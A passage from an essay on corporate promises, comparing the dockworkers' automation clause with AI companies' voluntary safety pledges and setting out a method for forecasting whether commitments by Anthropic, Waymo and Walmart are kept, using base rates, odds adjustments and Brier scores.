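A contract lets the people who were made a promise enforce it. The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the U.S. East and Gulf coasts, struck for three days in October 2024, partly over automation. Its six-year agreement with the employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance, runs until September 30, 2030. The terms below are as commonly reported, and the contract itself is the authority if there is any doubt.

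Employers may not build fully automated terminals or use fully automated equipment, meaning machines that work without human interaction. They may bring in partly automated equipment, such as cranes that people supervise remotely, but only after agreeing with the union on staffing and job protections. A joint committee considers proposals for new technology. If its members cannot agree, the dispute can go to an arbitrator, whose decision is binding.

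The dockworkers' clause defines what it forbids and when it ends. An employer cannot weaken it by publishing a new version with a justification, because any change needs the union's consent. The union also does not have to persuade an attorney general to act. Amazon's statement that robots "work alongside" people has none of these features.

The union is well placed to notice a breach because its members work next to the equipment. In June 2024, under the previous contract, it broke off talks after learning that a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was using an automated gate to process trucks without its members. Anthropic could not directly observe whether the Pentagon kept to its contract.

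The clause protects jobs only at employers covered by the agreement, and partly automated equipment can still reduce the number of workers a port needs over time. After September 2030 the union will have to bargain for it again, perhaps against employers who have found cheaper ways to move cargo. The employers agreed to it only because the union could close the ports. A county official near Amazon's warehouse in Stone Mountain doesn't have that power, but a county offering tax relief to a company could require a stated number of permanent jobs in return.

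### Pledges as drafts for law

Supporters of voluntary pledges say that companies can test a rule before lawmakers impose it on everyone, and the AI laws provide some evidence for this. California's legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers had already made published frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough. New York's legislature repeated the point. The laws then made the frameworks compulsory for large developers.

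Amodei's proposals of November 2026 would also write into federal law some measures that a company has already tried. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews each of his principles. They include outside evaluators with employee-like access, which Anthropic had already given METR, and a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, which Anthropic had begun testing in a 14-day trial. Lawmakers can learn from the trial whether the speed limit is workable, and rivals will find it harder to argue that it is impossible. Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and says that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes.

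Lawmakers who copy a company's practice may copy its weaknesses too. Mowshowitz thinks that even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate", and if he is right, a law based on them would also be inadequate. SB 53 kept the companies' practice of writing their own thresholds, and outsiders still cannot easily tell when a company has crossed one.

Critics also argue that pledges and light disclosure rules use up time. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* points out that almost three years passed between the launch of ChatGPT and the passage of SB 53, a fairly light law. In early 2026, Amodei wrote that he expected powerful AI within one or two years, and he wanted transparency rules first and binding ones later. If his estimate is right, the binding rules would probably arrive too late.

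The theory of preemption supports the critics more than it first seems to. In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, consumers give up on a law because companies have already provided most of what it would achieve. That is a reasonable bargain if companies cannot undo what they have provided, and a factory that has installed a filter will usually leave it in place. But an AI company can quickly withdraw a pledge, and if lawmakers have held off because of that pledge, the public is left without either the pledge or the law.

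This is hard to show for AI, because nobody knows which laws would have passed if companies had promised nothing. The carmakers' braking pledge suggests that the risk depends on what companies do in the meantime. NHTSA took eight years after the pledge to adopt a binding rule, but by then the carmakers had put the promised brakes in nearly every new car.

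## How to put a probability on a commitment

A city's transit agency pays for a night bus in a district that a robotaxi company has promised to serve by next January. Whether the agency should drop the bus depends on how likely the company is to start service on time. The agency can estimate that probability from how often companies have kept similar promises, then adjust for what is unusual about this one.

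### Start with similar promises

The first step is to choose a reference class, a set of past promises that resemble the new one. If companies kept k of the n promises in the class, a reasonable estimate of the base rate is

(k + 1)/(n + 2)

The formula adds one imaginary kept promise and one imaginary broken promise to the record, which stops a short record from producing extreme estimates. If companies kept 2 of 10 promises, the estimate is 3/12, or 25 percent. One kept promise out of one gives 67 percent instead of 100, and a class of promises with no record gives 50 percent.

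The choice of reference class usually matters more than the formula. For a new Waymo plan to enter more cities, the fifteen vehicle timetables compared earlier give 3/17, or 18 percent. Waymo's own two expansions of a working service, both on time, give 3/4, or 75 percent. The second class is a closer match but has only two cases. One solution is to start from the larger class's 18 percent and adjust upward for Waymo's own record.

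The entries should also be independent. Twenty carmakers out of twenty kept the braking pledge, which gives 21/22, or 95 percent. But they made one joint pledge under the same two monitors, and if it counts as a single success, the estimate is 67 percent. A sensible figure for the next pledge of that kind is between the two.

### Adjust the odds

The second step is to turn the base rate p into odds, p/(1 − p), and multiply them by a factor for each important way the new promise differs from the class. Dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds turns them back into a probability. For example, a base rate of 25 percent is odds of 1 to 3. If the forecaster assigns a factor of 4 because an independent group will monitor the new promise, the odds become 4 to 3, or a probability of 57 percent.

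The factor of 4 is a judgement that monitoring is four times as common among promises companies keep as among promises they break. The studies of environmental pledges do not supply such a number for automation. A factor of 2 would give 40 percent and a factor of 8 would give 73 percent, so the forecaster should report that range along with the 57 percent.

These factors are starting points for someone with no better information. They are judgements too, based loosely on the evidence about monitoring, cost and law.

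| Feature of the promise | Factor |
|---|---|
| An independent monitor publishes the company's progress | 2 to 4 |
| Outsiders have no way to check | 1/2 |
| The company already does the promised thing on a small scale | 3 |
| Keeping the promise costs little | 2 |
| Rivals gain ground while the company keeps the promise | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| A contract or permit that the company cannot rewrite backs the promise | 2 to 4 |
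| A law enforces a text that the company can rewrite | 1 to 1.5 |

A factor applies only if the feature is unusual for the class. If every promise in the class had a monitor, the base rate already reflects monitoring. When the factors multiply to more than 10 or less than 1/10, the forecaster has probably chosen the wrong class.

### Discount a limit

A promise not to do something can fail to protect people in three ways. The company can change the wording before anything tests it, the company can break the promise when the test comes, or the promise can leave out much of what people are worried about. The discounted value of a limit is therefore

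(chance that the wording survives) × (chance of compliance if it does) × (share of the concern it covers)

If a company weakens or drops such rules at a steady rate of r a year, the chance that the wording survives for t years is e^(−rt). At 0.3 a year over two years, that is e^(−0.6), or about 0.55. Multiplying that by an 80 percent chance of compliance and 60 percent coverage gives 0.55 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 0.26.

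The 0.26 is the share of the concern that the promise would remove on average. The probability that the company keeps its word is higher, at 0.55 × 0.8, or 44 percent. Someone who took the promise at face value would use 1 instead of 0.26.

The base rate and odds adjustment from the first two steps give the chance that a company complies with a commitment if its wording survives. A company that rewrites every inconvenient rule could therefore have a perfect compliance record even if few of its commitments keep their original wording.

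### Turn past delays into dates

For a timetable, a range of dates is more useful than a single probability, because a customer may be able to live with six months' delay but not with five years. The delays in the reference class supply the range. These are the figures for the fifteen vehicle timetables:

| Time after the promised date | Delivered | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 2 of 15 | 18 percent |
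| Within one year | 3 of 13 | 27 percent |
| Within two years | 6 of 13 | 47 percent |
| Within three years | 7 of 13 | 53 percent |

The later rows leave out two Tesla promises that are only 11 months overdue, since nobody knows yet whether Tesla will deliver within the year. Promises many years overdue still count as failures. Dropping them because they have no delivery date would make companies look much faster than they are.

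### Anthropic's 14-day wait

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes in full a passage in which Anthropic commits "as an experiment" not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training it. The claim to forecast is that on November 30, 2027, a wait of at least 14 days is still in force and Anthropic has followed it for every qualifying model.

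Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, or about 2.5 times a year up to now. Most of those revisions did not weaken any given rule. At that rate, if they all had, a rule would have only an 8 percent chance of lasting a year. The duty to pause lasted 2.4 years, which suggests a rate of about 0.4 a year for a single rule, but one case is weak evidence.

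An experiment is easier to end than a policy, so a reasonable central estimate of the rate is 0.5 a year, with a range from 0.25 to 1. That gives the wait a 61 percent chance of lasting the year, with a range from 37 to 78 percent. Lengthening the wait would count as keeping it, and BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei said Anthropic may increase the number of days. The rate should fall if Anthropic writes the wait into its Responsible Scaling Policy, because the board must approve changes to that document and the company must publish them by the day they take effect.

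The reference class for compliance is Anthropic's promises that events have tested. It kept four: the weapons safeguards for Claude Opus 4, the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, access for outside evaluators, and its two limits on military use, counted as one. It fell short on one, the 2024 round of model tests. Under Laplace's rule of succession, keeping four of five gives a probability of 5/7, or 71 percent. A two-week wait is a small burden compared with a pause, and multiplying the odds by 2 to reflect this raises the estimate to 83 percent. Multiplying by 1 and by 4 instead gives a range of 71 to 91 percent.

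That class leaves out the public goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap, and the company has met at least three of them. One was to build an internal method that did at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward program at finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished in October 2026, almost three months early. Adding the three goals would raise the base rate to 80 percent, but the company chose goals it thought it could reach, so they are weaker evidence of whether it will keep a rule that gets in its way.

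The chance that Anthropic keeps the promise for the year is 0.61 × 0.83, or about 51 percent, with a range of 26 to 71 percent.

Coverage depends on what someone is worried about. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model to estimate how far such waits would delay two milestones:

| Step | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
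|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide distributions, and they assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. If the goal is the delay that Amodei wants the law to require, the 14-day wait provides roughly a fifth of it. A range of 0.1 to 0.25 is reasonable for that fraction, because Anthropic apparently decides which models qualify. The discounted value is then 0.51 × 0.2, or about 10 percent, with a range of 3 to 18 percent.

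Coverage affects this answer more than any plausible change in the other two inputs. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If "many" means four, a four-week delay covers about 2 percent of the slowdown needed, and the promise is worth about 1 percent. Someone who only wants a new model kept away from its successor until staff have had time to examine it might put coverage at 60 percent, which makes the promise worth about 30 percent.

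### Waymo's million rides a week

In February, Waymo (2026) said it was "laying the groundwork" for service in more than 20 additional cities that year. Nobody can usefully forecast whether it will meet that commitment, because test drives would satisfy the wording. For the same reason, the number of cities opened since then cannot show whether Waymo has done what it said.

A better candidate is the target that Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, gave the same month. *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026* (2026) gives the target as more than a million paid U.S. rides a week by the end of the year. Sacra, which researches private companies, puts the weekly count at more than 500,000 on November 4. Waymo would have to roughly double that by December 31, so the chance that it meets the target on time is below 1 percent. It is more useful to estimate how late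 Waymo will be.

Waymo will almost certainly miss the date, so the class should exclude the two timetables that companies met on time. That leaves eleven late promises that are at least a year old or already fulfilled. Companies delivered one of them within a year of the deadline, four within two years and five within three. The base rates are 15, 38 and 46 percent. Unlike most companies in the class, Waymo is expanding a working service, so a factor of 3 is fair.

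| Waymo reaches a million weekly rides by | Base rate | After a factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 15 percent | 35 percent |
| End of 2028 | 38 percent | 65 percent |
| End of 2029 | 46 percent | 72 percent |

Factors of 1 and 6 would put the figure for 2027 between 15 and 52 percent.

Recent growth gives a separate check. Hubbard found that Waymo's California rides rose 50 percent in the year to September. At that rate, the national total would double in 1.7 years and reach a million weekly rides in mid-2028, which fits the table. But Sacra's figures show Waymo going from 450,000 weekly rides in December 2025 to just over 500,000 eleven months later. At that growth rate, reaching a million would take about six more years. A reasonable forecast is mid-2028, with a one in ten chance that it happens before mid-2027 and a one in ten chance that it happens after 2032.

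This forecast depends most on the growth in rides. Waymo's 4,000 cars each give about 125 rides a week, so the 8,000 it reportedly wants by the end of 2026 would give a million rides a week if they stayed as busy. Waymo plans to pay for part of the expansion with the $5 billion it recently borrowed (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). But more cars may not bring proportionally more riders. In the third quarter, Waymo drove 18 percent more miles in California than in the second but gave 3 percent fewer rides.

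The freeway ban could also slow growth. Hubbard calculates that weekly rides in California averaged about 288,000 in July and August, 9 percent below June, and notes that the drop coincided with that summer's freeway pause. Rides recovered in September as freeway access returned.

### Walmart's flat headcount

With the 3 percent tolerance suggested earlier, Walmart's forecast of a flat headcount comes true if its worldwide total in September 2028 is within 63,000 of 2.1 million.

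There is no good record of similar forecasts, and with no past cases to count, the starting estimate is 50 percent. A forecaster can do a little better by estimating how much a large retailer's headcount usually changes in three years. If the change follows a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 4 percent, the chance of staying within 3 percent is 55 percent. The 4 percent is a judgement, and anyone with Walmart's past annual reports could replace it with a calculated figure. A standard deviation of 3 percent would raise the chance to 68 percent, and one of 6 percent would lower it to 38 percent.

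The probability depends more on how "flat" is defined than on the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 4 percent, the chance that headcount stays flat is 38 percent if "flat" means within 2 percent, and 79 percent if it means within 5 percent. Rounding can also hide job losses. If Walmart reports its headcount to the nearest 100,000, it could go from 2.14 million to 2.06 million, a loss of 80,000 jobs, and report 2.1 million both times.

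Even a correct forecast is of limited use to someone considering a job at one store, because Walmart could close that store, cut its hours or hire in another country without changing its total headcount. If the forecast covers a fifth of that person's concern, multiplying its probability by one fifth gives about 11 percent.

| Claim | Central estimate | Range | Input that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
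| Anthropic keeps the 14-day wait until November 30, 2027 | 51 percent | 26 to 71 | Survival of the wording |
| Expected share of the concern that the wait covers | 10 percent | 3 to 18 | What the concern is |
| Waymo reaches a million weekly U.S. rides by the end of 2027 | 35 percent | 15 to 52 | Growth in rides |
| Walmart's headcount is flat in September 2028 | 55 percent | 38 to 68 | Definition of "flat" |

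### Rely on the promise or pay for a safeguard

The transit agency can keep its night bus for another year for $400,000. If it drops the bus and the robotaxis are late, it will have to hire emergency transport for $1.5 million. Dropping the bus costs an average of (1 − p) × $1.5 million, where p is the chance that the robotaxis arrive on time. The two options cost the same when p is about 73 percent.

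If the agency's estimate is 57 percent, dropping the bus costs about $645,000 on average, so the agency should keep it. The decision is the same across the range of 40 to 73 percent, since even at 73 percent keeping the bus costs about as much as dropping it. The agency therefore has no reason to spend more time refining the estimate.

The agency does have reason to ask for a better promise. If the company agrees by contract to pay the agency $500,000 if it is late, the agency's loss falls to $1 million and the break-even point falls to 60 percent. The penalty also gives the company a reason to be on time. If the agency doubles the odds to account for that, its estimate rises from 57 to 73 percent and its expected loss falls to about $270,000. The estimate is then above the break-even point, so the agency can drop the bus.

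The discounted value of a limit works in a similar way. Suppose a business expects to lose an average of $500,000 a year to criminals misusing AI models, and an AI company's safety pledge has a discounted value of 0.26. The pledge reduces the expected loss to about $370,000. A monitoring service that halves the remaining loss would save about $185,000, so it is worth buying at $150,000. If the managers were certain that the company would keep its pledge, which would prevent 60 percent of the loss, they would expect the service to save only $100,000 and would turn it down.

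These calculations treat a small chance of a huge loss the same as a small loss that is certain. A business that could not survive the huge loss should pay for the safeguard even when going without it costs less on average.

### Change the estimate when something happens

New evidence changes the odds in the same way as the features of the promise did. The forecaster estimates how likely the evidence would be if the company were going to keep its promise and how likely it would be otherwise, then multiplies the odds of the promise being kept by the ratio of the first to the second. Missed interim dates, softer wording and the departure of the executive responsible are warning signs.

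Waymo's reported plan for 8,000 cars offers an early test of whether it will reach a million weekly rides by the end of 2027. If it has 8,000 cars in January 2027, multiplying the odds by 3 would raise the chance from 35 to 62 percent. If it has fewer than 5,000, halving the odds would lower the chance from 35 to 21 percent.

Outside reviews can reveal signs that a company has not pointed out. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The pressure to change a rule grows as models approach the point where it applies. A forecaster who had given Anthropic a 70 percent chance of leaving its automated-research threshold unchanged for a year might therefore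 halve the odds, which lowers the probability to 54 percent.

The absence of a leak is also evidence that a company kept its commitment, but it is usually weak evidence. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader argued that someone inside Anthropic would blow the whistle if the pretraining delay were a cover for racing ahead. The same argument applies to the 14-day wait. If a breach would have a 30 percent chance of being exposed by an insider within a year, a year without a leak multiplies the odds of compliance by 1/0.7, or 1.43, which raises the estimate from 83 to 88 percent.

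### Score the forecasts

A forecaster who never checks old estimates can't know whether the factors set by judgment are any good. One way to check them is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

If Anthropic keeps its wait, Waymo misses a million rides by the end of 2027 and Walmart's headcount stays flat, the three forecasts here score

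(0.49² + 0.35² + 0.45²)/3 ≈ 0.19

If all three go the other way, the score is about 0.33. Three forecasts are too few to separate skill from luck, and a useful record needs dozens.

The score also needs a baseline. Where companies meet 13 percent of their dates, someone who forecasts 13 percent for every promise scores about 0.11 without knowing anything about any one of them. A forecaster who studies each company should beat that score.

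Only events can be scored, so the forecaster should record survival and compliance as separate forecasts and leave out coverage. If Anthropic drops the wait before training a model that qualifies, the survival forecast was wrong, but the compliance forecast was never tested. For a range of dates, each date in the table is a separate yes-or-no forecast.

### Errors that distort the answer

Forecasters often count the same feature twice. A promise may have an independent monitor, a public annual report and a requirement to disclose data, but all three may amount to the same monitor publishing the same figures. Starting from 25 percent, multiplying the odds by 4 for the monitor gives 57 percent. Doubling the odds again for the report would raise that to 73 percent without any new information. The same thing happens with warning signs. METR published its estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving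 its models on the same day as its review of the risk report, and both came from one assessment. Halving the odds once for that assessment would cut the 70 percent estimate to 54 percent, but halving them for each publication would cut it to 37 percent.

A revision is not necessarily a sign of bad faith, and it can strengthen some rules while weakening others. Anthropic's July 2026 revision weakened one check by reducing guaranteed access to complete risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. It strengthened another by requiring the company to disclose when it redacts the public version. A forecaster should count only revisions that weaken the rule in question. These make the rule less likely to survive even if the company acted honestly, though honesty about the change is a reason to expect better compliance with the remaining rules.

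Giving a promise no chance of being kept is a mistake, as is trusting it completely. Companies met none of the eight driverless timetables they announced before 2020, but the formula still gives the next one a 10 percent chance. Zero is a bad estimate because no evidence can change it, since zero odds multiplied by any factor are still zero. It also hides differences between weak promises. Häggström calculates that 14-day waits over six generations of models would gain 84 days at most, and thinks the offer is hopelessly inadequate when Anthropic could stop altogether. Lifland also wants a much longer wait, but calls the 14-day version "non-negligible" and sees value in practicing the technique. He estimates that the 14-day waits would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks, compared with two or three days for the six-week pretraining delay.
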